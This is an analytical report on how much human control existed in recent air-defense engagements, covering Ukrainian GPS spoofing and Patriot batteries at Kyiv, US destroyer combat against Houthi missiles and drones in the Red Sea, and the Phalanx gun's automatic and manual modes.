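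With spoofing, operators skip several steps of the engagement sequence, including aiming at each drone. One transmitter can mislead many drones at once, so a large salvo does not overload it the way it overloads a gun crew. CSIS (2025) describes Ukraine relying more on electronic warfare because Russia launched so many Shaheds each night.

The human decision is where and when to transmit false GPS signals, which reach every receiver in the area. In October 2024 a Ukrainian posted that her phone showed her in Belarus and had changed its clock. The General Staff said its defenses against air attacks could cause such errors, according to The Record's *Ukrainian military’s anti-drone GPS spoofing spills into civilians’ phones*. It is not public who switches Pokrova on or whether software can do so alone.

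A diverted drone also keeps flying with its explosives on board. Between 24 and 26 November 2024, 43 Shaheds crossed from Ukraine into Belarus, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology*. Others crash when they run out of fuel, and where they land is partly luck.

### Patriot at Kyiv, 16 May 2023

Patriot crews around Kyiv had far less time than the gun teams. Ukraine's first battery went into service on 21 April 2023 and its second on 27 April. On 4 May one of the batteries shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had described as unstoppable.

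Twelve days later Russia attacked the batteries. Colonel Serhii Yaremenko, who commanded the brigade operating them, said 16 ballistic targets came from different directions almost simultaneously, most of them heading for the Patriot system. Romanenko (2023), in *Commander of anti-aircraft gunners tells how they shot down Kinzhal hypersonic missiles*, quotes him as saying that the crews divided the targets by sector and destroyed them all. Six were Kinzhals. ArmyInform's *He shot down two Russian aircraft with one missile* (2026), based on an Air Force profile of battalion commander Viacheslav Aheiev, says the engagement took just over a minute.

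If the defenders took 70 seconds, they destroyed a missile every 4.4 seconds on average. Two batteries sharing the work equally would each have had about nine seconds per missile. An operator can press a button that often but cannot check much in between.

Ihnat gave the most direct evidence about the firing mode on television on 17 May, when he answered Russia's claim that it had destroyed a Patriot. *Impossible to destroy Patriot system with Kinzhal missile* (Roshchina, 2023) reports him as saying that the automatic mode lets Patriot shoot down targets without human intervention, as it had the previous night. Espreso's *Patriot system cannot be destroyed with Kinzhal missile* quotes him directly in very similar words.

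This probably means the crews used automatic mode. But "last night" could refer only to the shootdowns, and the part about human intervention could describe what Patriot can do in general. Ihnat was a spokesman trying to reassure the public, and the English versions are translations.

The crews' accounts suggest that people, rather than the system, fired the missiles, though they do not rule out automatic mode. The Economist mentions a "launch order" for the first Kinzhal on 4 May without saying who gave it. In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, an operator named Dmytro says his crew has at most ten seconds after a warning to switch on the radar, find a ballistic missile and engage it. Sometimes they launch as soon as the system locks on, with "maybe one second to think." Yaremenko said he was in touch with the division commander during the attack on 16 May, but did not say that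 either of them approved each shot.

Because Dmytro has only one second, the difference between the modes is smaller than it sounds. In semi-automatic mode he could refuse to fire, but he would have almost nothing to go on except the software's label. The crew had more influence earlier, when it chose the search mode and turned the radar toward the expected attack. Dmytro says turning the radar takes up to five seconds, a large part of the time available.

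Trusting the label was also safer in Kyiv than it had been in Iraq in 2003, because Ukraine had closed its airspace to civilian flights and many real missiles were incoming, though trusting a false one could still have killed a Ukrainian pilot.

The crews had little Patriot training, which Hawley, the US Army psychologist, would have considered dangerous. Aheiev, who had already commanded Soviet missile units in combat, said in Defence Blog's *Ukraine says Patriot intercepted over 140 ballistic missiles* that even three months of training had been too long, because Patriot was easy to learn after "manual" Soviet equipment. Dmytro, who came from an IT job, says he needed about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. The crews seem to have learned to operate a highly automated system quickly, but learning when to doubt it may take longer, and the successes at Kyiv do not show whether the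 crews can do so.

The result on 16 May is also less certain than Ukraine's statements suggest. Espreso's *Patriot system cannot be destroyed* (2023) counts 18 cruise and ballistic missiles in the whole attack, so only two could have been cruise missiles if Yaremenko's 16 were all ballistic. Some reports said part of a Patriot system was damaged, though the United States did not confirm this. Falling debris could have caused damage even if the crews hit every missile. In Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype*, US air defense officer Peter Mitchell calls the raid a saturation attack. Russia clearly intended to saturate the batteries, but if Ukraine's account is right, it did not succeed.

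### What the interception rates count

Ukraine's defenses were less successful across the country as a whole than at Kyiv. In April 2024, *Iran’s Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now* (Carter and Kagan, 2024) estimated that Ukraine had been stopping 46% of all missiles and 16% of ballistic missiles in recent large strikes. Carter and Kagan, who work for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) and the Critical Threats Project, two research groups in Washington, first gave 46% as the rate for ballistic missiles and later corrected it.

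New York Times reporter Marc Santora cited a 2023 CSIS count for Kyiv, and Yaremenko gave his own brigade's record in Euromaidan Press' *All 20 Russian Kinzhal hypersonic missiles targeting Kyiv intercepted by Patriot* (2024). The November 2024 figures come from the Ukrainian Air Force, via UAS Vision and C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine using ‘spoofing’ technology to divert Russian Shahed Drones into Belarus*.

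| Threat | Result | Place and period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise missiles and drones | Often over 75% | Ukraine, to April 2024 | Carter and Kagan |
| All missiles | About 46% | Ukraine, recent large strikes to April 2024 | Carter and Kagan |
| Ballistic missiles | About 16% | Ukraine, recent large strikes to April 2024 | Carter and Kagan |
| Ballistic missiles | 34 of 34 | Kyiv, May and June 2023 | CSIS, cited by Santora |
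| Kinzhal missiles | All 20 | Kyiv, May 2023 to July 2024 | Yaremenko |
| Drones | 87 of 90 | Ukraine, 31 December 2023 | Ukrainian military, cited by Santora |
| Drones | 76 of 188 shot down, 95 diverted | Ukraine, night of 25 November 2024 | C-UAS Hub and UAS Vision |

The national rate of 16% and the perfect scores at Kyiv can both be right, because only a few places had Patriots. A Patriot commander told Santora that while his crews defended Kyiv, "Odesa was being destroyed." If Patriots stopped 90% of the ballistic missiles that came within their reach, a national rate of 16% would mean that only about 18% of the missiles came within reach. Ukraine was also running out of interceptors by April 2024. The low national rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the software or the crews performed.

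The overall interception rate for missiles depends heavily on the mix Russia fires. The rate is 75% for cruise missiles and 16% for ballistic missiles, so an equal mix would give 45.5%, close to the published 46%. If Russia fired a larger share of ballistic missiles, the overall rate would fall even if every crew did as well as before.

Nearly all of these numbers come from the Ukrainian military, which is reporting on its own performance. Independent groups sort and compare them but often depend on the same statements. For example, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* uses official figures and other public sources to separate drones that Ukraine intercepted from those that hit their targets, went missing or flew back to Russia or Belarus.

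Ukraine's success rate against drones depends heavily on whether missing drones count as successes. On the night of 25 November 2024, Ukraine shot down 40% of the drones, but counting the 95 diverted ones raises the rate to 91%. The other 17 are unaccounted for, and some may have hit something. A week later, 50 of 110 drones were "lost," according to ISW figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare to redirect Shahed drones*. Officials use "lost" for drones that fail to reach their targets, reportedly because of electronic warfare. A spoofed drone is hard to distinguish on radar from one that had engine trouble.

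Decoys distort the count further. Russia probably launched many cheap drones to reveal and exhaust the defenses, ISW argued in a text republished by The Odessa Journal. Suppose 100 drones arrive, 50 of them decoys without explosives, and the defenders stop every decoy and 40 of the armed drones. The official interception rate is 90%, but 10 of the 50 armed drones got through.

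## The Red Sea, October 2023 to January 2025: how destroyer crews decided to fire

At around 4 p.m. on 19 October 2023, an announcement aboard the destroyer USS Carney ordered everyone to clear the weather decks, the parts of a ship open to the sky. Justin Parker, a radar technician, was in the sleeping quarters and had never heard that order before. Then the ship began firing missiles and its five-inch gun. The Navy account *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024) reports that the ship shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours in the Red Sea, and calls the engagement the most intense combat by a US warship since the Second World War.

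The weapons came from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and attacked Israel and merchant ships over the war in Gaza. Clay Today reported that these weapons were probably heading for Israel. Task & Purpose's *Navy destroyer shot down missiles, drones over nine hours* noted that the Pentagon at first mentioned only three missiles and "several" drones. Rooney's article dates the fight to both 17 October and 19 October.

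Nineteen targets in ten hours is an average of one every 32 minutes. The Navy has not published the actual spacing, and several may have arrived together, but that rate is far from saturation. Similarly, the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier jets shot down 17 drones and missiles in ten hours on 26 December, according to Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. In TWZ's *What Red Sea Battles Have Taught The Navy About A Future China*, retired warship captain Jan van Tol spoke of "relative dribbles of Houthi attacks" compared with what China could fire. A destroyer could usually engage everything that came at it, but for months its crew had to work out which objects on its screens were threats, with only seconds to decide on a few of them.

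### Inside the combat information center

Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired officers for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* and reports that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch in the combat information center at any time. The tactical action officer leads them. Air warfare specialists look for incoming missiles and approve firing orders, while others monitor ships, submarines and electronic signals. Everyone wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

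A captain can authorize the tactical action officer to fire the ship's weapons, so the ship can respond if an attack begins while the captain is asleep. Commander Jeremy Robertson, Carney's captain, told reporters that he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers. A Navy photograph in Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat* shows him in the center during the October fight. It is not public how much authority he had delegated or who ordered each shot. US captains may fire in self-defense without asking a superior, and in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea*, a lawyer from the Eisenhower carrier group describes training every unit on that authority. But confusion over who could attack targets ashore caused delays.

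To identify an unknown object, the tactical action officer first "hooks" its track, which means selecting it on the screen. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that if, for example, he hooked an unknown track at 10,000 feet (about 3,000 meters), flying toward the carrier at 340 knots (630 km/h), he would first think it was a US F/A-18 coming home, and the ship's other systems would soon confirm it.

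In the Red Sea, though, a drone might appear at the same bearing and distance as the jet, but lower. The radar or its operators can then "swap tracks" and switch the jet's and drone's labels. To catch this, crews hook the tracks again and repeat the checks. The former captain called that hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

A label can also come from another ship. Ships and aircraft share tracks over a data network called Link 16, and the former captain said that someone on the network can force an identification onto a track even if another crew disagrees. This settles arguments quickly, but a captain may have to decide whether to shoot at something that another crew has wrongly marked as hostile.

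Sand and heat add false radar echoes. Crews often see "leaders", long lines on the radar that look like something approaching at 780 knots (about 1,440 km/h) and then vanish. A real missile at that speed would cover 20 km in 50 seconds. Aegis removes some of this clutter, and crews dismiss more of it themselves. The former captain worried that crews could get so used to dismissing false echoes that they would dismiss a real missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and believed a false missile symbol.

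By January 2025 the Houthis had not hit a US warship, but in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg had shot down an American F/A-18. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer who was following the campaign from afar, told Ziezulewicz that crews were "by and large" handling their engagements correctly. He was gloomier than some of his colleagues, though, and put the lack of hits on US warships partly down to luck. He said that ships' systems regularly fail and that the Navy often reassigns sailors after a watch team has trained together.

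### Seconds to decide on a ballistic missile

The Houthis were the first to fire anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat. The Palestine Chronicle, a partisan outlet, quoted Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, as telling CBS that there were about 75 seconds between the launch of such a missile and its impact. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, which covers a February 2024 report by the CBS program *60 Minutes*, doesn't include that figure, but it does include Cooper's better-known figure of 9 to 15 seconds for the captain's decision.

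Other officers gave roughly similar figures. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, spoke in the same broadcast. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, head of the Navy's surface forces, gave his estimate at a conference that month, according to Navy Times (2024), and Robertson spoke to reporters in May.

| Officer | Time | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper | About 75 seconds | Launch to impact |
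| McLane | 60 to 90 seconds | Launch until the destroyer has to shoot the missile down |
| Smith | One to two minutes | How far away in time the ship detects the missile |
| Cooper and Smith | 9 to 15 seconds | The captain's decision |
| Robertson | 9 to 20 seconds | Detecting the missile and deciding what to do, "from start to finish" |

The 75 seconds must describe a shot from fairly close. Cooper put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles per hour (4,800 km/h), so it would cover 100 km in 75 seconds. Some of the Houthis' missiles could reach about 300 miles (480 km), and a shot from that distance would take six minutes at the same speed. McLane also blamed the confined geography for the short times. A ship in the Bab al-Mandab, the 20-mile-wide strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, would have had some of the shortest.

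The Navy has not explained why a 75-second missile flight leaves only 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to fire, but an invented example shows how it could. Suppose the radar detects the missile 20 seconds after launch, and the software needs another 10 to work out where it is going. The interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach the missile, and the crew wants to destroy it at least 8 seconds before impact. The ship must then fire within 42 seconds of the missile's launch, which leaves the captain 12 seconds to decide. Letting the software fire by itself would save at most those 12 seconds, while detecting the missile 12 seconds sooner would double the captain's decision time.

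In this example, the crew doesn't have time to fire one interceptor, see whether it hits, and then fire another from the same distance. If they want a second chance, they have to launch both interceptors at the start. That may be one reason the Navy fired an average of about two rounds per incoming missile, a figure McLane gave in TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired In Ongoing Red Sea*.

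Robertson said that in those seconds his crew had to determine whether the missile was coming toward them, whether they could reach it, and whether anyone was on deck, where a launch could hurt them. The computers can calculate the first two, so the captain largely accepts or rejects their result. The crew can deal with the third in advance. Sailors on Mason learned to clear the weather decks in case they had to fire and then wrote this into their procedures, according to USNI News' *Crew of USS Mason Adapted to Demands of Intense Red Sea Deployment*.

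Crews rarely had to consider whether the object was friendly. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that he can recognize a missile by its speed and because it is coming from Yemen. The captain of USS Vincennes had more than ten times as long to decide in 1988, but the aircraft he was tracking was harder to identify.

### Drones that look like aircraft

Slow drones gave crews much more time. At an assumed 180 km/h, a drone needs more than 13 minutes to cover 40 km, which is long enough for a crew to check its track several times and ask the carrier whether it is one of its aircraft. "All these drones just act like airplanes," the same officer said, and an airplane may be friendly or hostile. He described the Red Sea as full of "gray zone contacts".

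Waiting to fire was also risky. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the Eisenhower carrier group, told *60 Minutes* that his ships would detect a reconnaissance drone and then come under missile attack five or ten minutes later. He concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to improve their aim. A crew that spent ten minutes confirming that a drone was not a friendly aircraft could therefore be giving the Houthis time to locate the ship.

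The choice of weapon also affected how much time a crew had. The SM-2, the Navy's standard air defense missile, can reach about 90 nautical miles (167 km), according to its manufacturer, while the five-inch gun can only hit a drone that is much closer. Robertson said his crew found some targets "predictable enough" for the gun, which saved missiles the ship could not quickly replace. Martin told TWZ that shell fragments could work well against aircraft but "not so much" against an anti-ship cruise missile.

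Letting a drone come closer gives the crew more time to identify it but less time to try something else if the gun misses. Tom Karako, a missile defense analyst, raised this risk with Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024). Pyle answered that the crew's safety came first and that the Navy would not field a cheaper weapon if it added unacceptable risk.

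Sometimes the crew had no choice. In June 2025, off Israel, the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner fired its five-inch gun at a drone that was already too close for the ship's missiles, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026). Even a slow drone can leave a crew very little time if it gets that close before anyone fires at it.

### Which Aegis mode the crews used

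The Aegis modes the destroyers used in these fights are not public, but the officers who described the fights spoke of people deciding whether to fire. Cooper, for example, described a captain deciding whether to shoot. *60 Minutes* reported that the decision to fire is made in the combat information center, and CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* says crews often have seconds to choose whether to engage and with which weapon.

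The officers' accounts are decent evidence that people took part, but weak evidence of whether the system was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. A captain has about 12 seconds to decide whether to approve the shot in semi-automatic mode or stop it in automatic mode, and might well describe either as deciding whether to shoot the missile down. None of the officers said what would have happened if the captain had done nothing.

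Some of their remarks could fit either mode. Robertson wanted confidence in systems "designed to detect that and make sure that the ship is protecting itself." In Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, he says the systems did exactly what the Navy designed them to do and the crew carried out its "pre-planned responses." A pre-planned response is normally a rehearsed drill, so the phrase does not show that software fired the missiles, but it suggests that the crew had made part of the decision before the attack.

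"Doctrine" is another ambiguous word. Lieutenant Jack Cabell, a fire control officer on Mason, told USNI News that his ship had developed its doctrine as the attacks went on. He could have meant Aegis doctrine statements, but sailors also use the word for written procedures, and the article's example, clearing the weather decks, seems to fit that second meaning.

A person probably approved most shots at slow drones, because crews had time, worried about hitting their own jets, and often had to choose between a missile and a gun. It is harder to tell whether a person approved each shot at a ballistic missile. A crew could write a rule for automatic mode that covered only very fast tracks descending from the direction of Yemen, and switch it on for the most dangerous part of a voyage. This would be sensible, since it would pose little danger to friendly aircraft, but there is no public evidence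 that any crew did it. The one intercept that drew wide attention to automatic fire, by USS Gravely in January 2024, involved a Phalanx gun.

The Navy could settle the question from its ships' recordings. The Pentagon published much of what the Vincennes tapes showed, but it has released nothing comparable about the Red Sea. The Navy blotted out the screens in the photograph of Carney's combat information center, and Robertson would not say which weapons he had fired.

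### 380 rounds, not 380 engagements

In January 2025 McLane did say what the surface fleet had fired in 15 months, a rare disclosure.

| Weapon | Main use | Rounds fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SM-2 | Aircraft, drones and cruise missiles at long range | 120 |
| SM-6 | The same targets, and ballistic missiles near the end of their flight | 80 |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 | Closer air threats (Sea Sparrow); ballistic missiles in mid-flight (SM-3) | 20 combined |
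| Five-inch gun | Ships, shore targets and some drones | 160 |

These add up to 380 rounds. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* reports that they were fired over "380 separate engagements", which is almost certainly a misreading. It would mean that every engagement took exactly one missile or shell, but McLane had said that ships were firing about two rounds per incoming missile. A gun crew would also normally fire several shells at a drone. If it fired ten each time, the 160 shells would account for only 16 engagements.

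The figures also cover more than the Red Sea. TWZ thinks the SM-3s probably include some fired at Iranian missiles heading for Israel in April 2024. The figures leave out whatever carrier jets fired, although aircraft carried out many of the engagements. According to TWZ, Navy ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles by then. Two weeks later, Cooper said US forces had shot down 480 drones alone, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). He may have included Air Force kills or used a different definition, so the two numbers should not be used in the same calculation.

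Those 200 missiles cost roughly $560 million, at about $2 million for an SM-2 and $4 million for an SM-6. McLane said captains were not worried about the cost, "nor should they be," but they did have to worry about running out. Robertson said Carney did not have an endless supply, which is why its crew looked for targets it could shoot with the gun instead.

### What shore teams changed between fights

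Much of the Navy's work to speed up these decisions took place ashore, between engagements. After Carney's first engagement, the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which writes tactics for surface ships, set up a round-the-clock watch to advise crews. According to Navy Times, crews sent the center a "storyboard" of each engagement from their point of view, along with recordings from their radars and combat systems. Specialists at the center and several Navy laboratories reviewed this material with Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software.

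USS Mason alone sent about five terabytes of recordings, USNI News reported. The recordings also corrected what people remembered. McLane told the January 2025 conference that analyzing the first engagement had taken about 40 days, but that the same work now took 48 hours, plus a few more hours for final checks. Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, recalled mailing Aegis tapes from his ship when he was young and waiting months for the results.

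Ships got back advice on tactics, radar settings and which buttons to press in a given situation. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who ran the center, told Navy Times that crews could set their systems to look for the speeds typical of Houthi weapons instead of those of Chinese or Russian ones. Sailor William Edenfield reported how the five-inch gun aboard Mason was performing, and technical experts came up with a different way to use the gun and its fire control system.

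Lockheed Martin and the Navy also changed the Aegis software. A process called Aegis Speed to Capability let them send small updates to ships without waiting for the next major version. The Abraham Lincoln carrier group tested some changes in training before ships in the Middle East received them. Marks said updates that help against drones had been "very successful", but would not describe them.

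A radar setting can affect whether a missile is intercepted as much as the captain's order does. If someone in Virginia narrows the range of speeds that the radar treats as suspicious, the crew sees fewer false tracks and has more time for each remaining one, but the change could also hide a weapon that flies at an unexpected speed. People had days to test and debate these settings, time that no captain had during an attack, and the software then applied them to every echo.

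By late 2024 the advice could arrive within hours of a battle. Cooper said the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale used analysis from San Diego to adjust its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before the Houthis attacked the ship near the Bab al-Mandab in November. At the end of that month, Stockdale and another destroyer, USS O'Kane, were escorting three American merchant ships in the Gulf of Aden. The destroyers stopped three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile without damage to any ship, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region.

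It is hard to tell how much the advice helped. Carney had stopped 19 weapons on its first day of combat, before the advice existed, so later successes are weak evidence that it worked. Nearly all the praise comes from Navy leaders, who have published no before-and-after figures on misses, false tracks or time per decision. Cutting the analysis from 40 days to two is still an improvement, because a crew that has misread its radar can find out before the next attack. Sam Tangredi of the Naval War College warned in Defense One that advanced systems can fail just when a captain needs them, so captains should know in advance what they will do if that happens.

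### The Red Sea since January 2025

The Houthis said they would halt their attacks after Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in January 2025, but the pause did not last. In March the United States began a bombing campaign in Yemen, Operation Rough Rider, and in May it reached a truce with the Houthis. Fabey's *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea* reports that both sides were keeping to the truce when Cooper testified to the Senate on 24 June.

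The truce did not end attacks on other ships. In July 2025 a Houthi attack on a merchant ship killed three mariners, according to a European naval force cited in CBS News' *Trump says Iran is making up strikes on ships*. In February 2026 the European Union extended its escort mission, Aspides, for another year. Admiral Nicolas Vaujour, head of the French Navy, said in Naval News' *Red Sea Crisis Reinforced Need to be Ready at Sea* that the Houthi threat continues.

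## The Phalanx shot by USS Gravely, 30 January 2024

At about 11:30 p.m. Yemeni time on 30 January 2024, the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024) reported this the same day and said there were no injuries or damage. It did not say which weapon Gravely used, how far away the missile was when it was shot down, or what its target was.

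CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* (2024) cites four unnamed officials who said the missile came within a mile of the ship before Gravely's Phalanx gun destroyed it. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, without needing a Phalanx. A senior defense official confirmed the gun's use to Navy Times, which gave the distance as a nautical mile (1.85 km).

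There is now little doubt that the Phalanx shot down the missile. Gravely's captain, Commander Brian Sánchez, discussed the engagement on the naval podcast Sea Control in February 2025. The summary of the episode, *Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*, calls it "the CIWS engagement on January 30th," using the Navy's other name for Phalanx. The one-mile figure has weaker support because the officials who gave it are anonymous and may all have read the same internal report.

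It is also uncertain whether the missile was heading for Gravely. CENTCOM did not say, though a Houthi spokesman claimed an attack on the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi missile got within a mile of a U.S. Navy destroyer*. In Rev's transcript of *60 Minutes*, Vice Admiral Cooper says that only a small percentage of Houthi weapons were aimed at US Navy ships. If this missile was flying toward a merchant ship and passed Gravely on the way, the destroyer was in less danger than the distance suggests.

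### Why the outer defenses did not stop it

A chart of a warship's defensive layers in the Los Angeles Times' 1991 *Shielding U.S. Warships* puts Phalanx at one mile, so the gun fired at about the distance the Navy meant it for. It is unclear why it had to fire at all. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Has Missile Drama* argues that no watch officer would choose to wait until a missile came within gun range, because its fragments could still hit the ship.

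Officials have not explained the incident. When The War Zone asked how Gravely had shot the missile down, one official cited operational security (*Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*). The official who spoke to Navy Times would not give an explanation either, but rejected any suggestion that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. It was also unclear how much danger the crew had been in, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024).

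Jan van Tol, the retired warship captain, told Navy Times that the missile may have been a sea-skimmer, which flies so low that a ship detects it late. Gravely may also have fired its five-inch gun and missed. Nobody outside the Navy knew whether the ship was carrying shorter-range Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles or had fired any.

Low flight alone probably doesn't explain how the missile got within Phalanx range. Suppose the ship's radar is 20 meters above the water and the missile flies at 3 meters and 290 m/s. The missile comes over the horizon about 26 km away, 88 seconds before impact. If the crew takes 20 seconds to identify it and launch an interceptor that averages 900 m/s, the two meet about eight nautical miles from the ship. If the interceptor misses, 51 seconds remain. If the crew then takes five seconds to recognize the miss and launch again, the second interceptor reaches the missile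 35 seconds before impact.

Something else would have had to go wrong for the missile to get within a mile of the ship. The radar might have lost it in clutter, the crew might have taken it for something harmless, or several interceptors might have missed. The first two would be failures to detect or identify the missile, and the third would be a failure of the weapons after the crew had identified it and fired. The public evidence doesn't favor any of these explanations.

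In May 2026, Osborn judged in *Ocean Warrior Defenses* that threats in the Middle East had not often come near enough for US warships to need their closest-range weapons.

### How the gun works

Phalanx, a six-barreled 20 mm gun, can carry out an entire engagement on its own because it has its own radars and computer. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a reference page from the American research group FAS, describes a search radar that looks for incoming objects and a separate tracking radar that aims the gun.

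Once the search radar detects an object, the computer evaluates whether it is a threat. The Navy built the gun to stop anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft, so a friendly jet flying low toward the ship could resemble a target. FAS's list of sensors consists of the two radars and, on later models, an infrared camera, and does not include IFF.

The tracking radar then follows the target while the gun turns toward the point where the bullets should meet it. Later models fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100.

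The tracking radar follows the bullets as well as the missile. If the bullets are passing to the left of the missile, the computer shifts the aim to the right while the gun is still firing. This correction, called closed-loop control, has a short delay. At an assumed average of 1,000 m/s, bullets need 1.4 seconds to meet a missile that was a nautical mile away when the gun fired, and by then about 100 more are in the air. The computer stops the gun once it assesses that the target has been destroyed.

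The gun has two main modes, which the crew can select from a panel beside the gun's equipment or one in the combat information center. In automatic mode, the computer picks out the threat, fires and assesses the result, while a human "on the loop" can override it and break off the engagement. In manual mode, the computer still finds the threat and aims, but it then displays a recommendation to fire and waits for a human "in the loop" to fire the gun.

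On some ships the choice may be made in the command system rather than at either panel. FAS describes an upgrade that lets that system control the gun's sensors, mode and doctrine. With the upgrade, a rule written for the whole ship could determine whether the gun waits for approval.

Later Phalanx models hold 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire. Gravely has only one Phalanx, on top of its rear superstructure. The gun can't fire through the front of the ship, so it might not be able to hit a missile coming over the bow unless the ship turned. It is far better suited to one missile on a clear bearing than to a salvo. If each missile takes three seconds of fire, a single gun can engage about two of those that come within a mile at the same time. Navy Times noted from CENTCOM's press statements that destroyers had mostly shot down one or two targets at a time, and van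 Tol told the paper that it remained to be seen how crews would handle coordinated salvos.

### Six seconds

At 290 m/s, a missile covers eight nautical miles in 51 seconds and one nautical mile in 6.4 seconds (44 and 5.5 seconds for ordinary miles). In 51 seconds, an officer can select the track, check its speed and bearing, ask another ship about it and order an interceptor, while 6.4 seconds is only enough for someone already watching the right panel to press a button.

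An invented example shows the effect of having to press that button. Suppose the gun is ready to fire when the missile is one nautical mile away, its bullets average 1,000 m/s, and the missile breaks up after bullets have been reaching it for two seconds. The gun fires at once in automatic mode but waits for the operator in manual mode.

| Operator's delay | Distance at which the missile breaks up | Time left before impact |
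| --- | --- | --- |
| None (automatic mode) | 860 meters | 3.0 seconds |
| 1 second | 630 meters | 2.2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 410 meters | 1.4 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 180 meters | 0.6 seconds |
| 4 seconds | Too late | None |

The distances matter because the wreckage keeps flying. In *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Lendon quotes Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, as saying that large pieces can travel up to 500 meters and can pierce unarmored parts of a ship from about 200 meters. By those figures, an operator who reacts within a second keeps the ship out of reach of the large pieces. If the operator takes three seconds, the missile is still stopped, but its wreckage may cause casualties.

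Schuster estimated that the missile Gravely shot down was flying at about 600 miles per hour (965 km/h) and was four seconds from impact when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it. At that speed, it would have been 1,070 meters away, a little farther out than the automatic case in the table. An outsider's estimate can't show that the gun fired automatically.

A ready operator could therefore have fired in time, but would have had almost no time to check anything first. Supervising automatic mode would have been no easier. In the example, the missile breaks up 3.4 seconds after the gun opens fire. If a supervisor needs two seconds to recognize a mistake, the gun has already fired 150 rounds by then. The US exemption for supervised defensive weapons is based on the assumption that an operator can step in, but at this distance the operator could do little more than cut a burst short.

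A person had time to think only about whether to let the gun fire by itself. A crew can make that decision hours ahead, on entering dangerous waters, or in the 51 seconds after a missile gets past the outer defenses. During the 1991 Gulf War, the crew of the battleship USS Missouri switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic when Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the ship, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. One missile fell into the sea and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other, so the guns never fired.

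Crews also prepare the gun in advance. CENTCOM's *USS Bainbridge Conducts a CWIS Pre-Action Calibration* (2026) shows the destroyer test-firing its Phalanx during the 2026 war with Iran, a procedure the Navy calls a pre-action calibration.

### Whether a person fired

The written record does not show whether a person fired Gravely's gun. CENTCOM did not mention the gun, and neither the unnamed officials nor the podcast summary specified its mode. Sánchez is best placed to answer, since he commanded the ship and has discussed the shot publicly.

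News reports called Phalanx "automated", which may be why many people thought the gun fired by itself. The word is accurate, but it also covers manual mode, in which the computer does everything except fire.

Automatic mode is still the better guess. The Navy built the gun for attacks that leave no time for discussion, and a crew that had just watched a missile get past its other weapons would have had good reason to stop requiring approval. But Gravely was operating with a carrier group, whose jets and helicopters gave the crew a reason to control the gun more tightly. The crew could also have used automatic mode with "hold fire" on, as USS Vincennes did with one of its guns in 1988, and released the gun only when the missile came close. The computer would then have chosen when to fire, seconds after a person gave permission.

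### USS Jarrett, 1991

A Phalanx left in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett had caused an accident on 25 February 1991, the day Iraq fired the Silkworms at Missouri. Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship when Missouri launched chaff, clouds of material that reflect radar and can draw a missile away from a ship. Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the bullets hit Missouri.

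According to GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon report, Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. They had lost most of their energy, and three left only dents. The fourth went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

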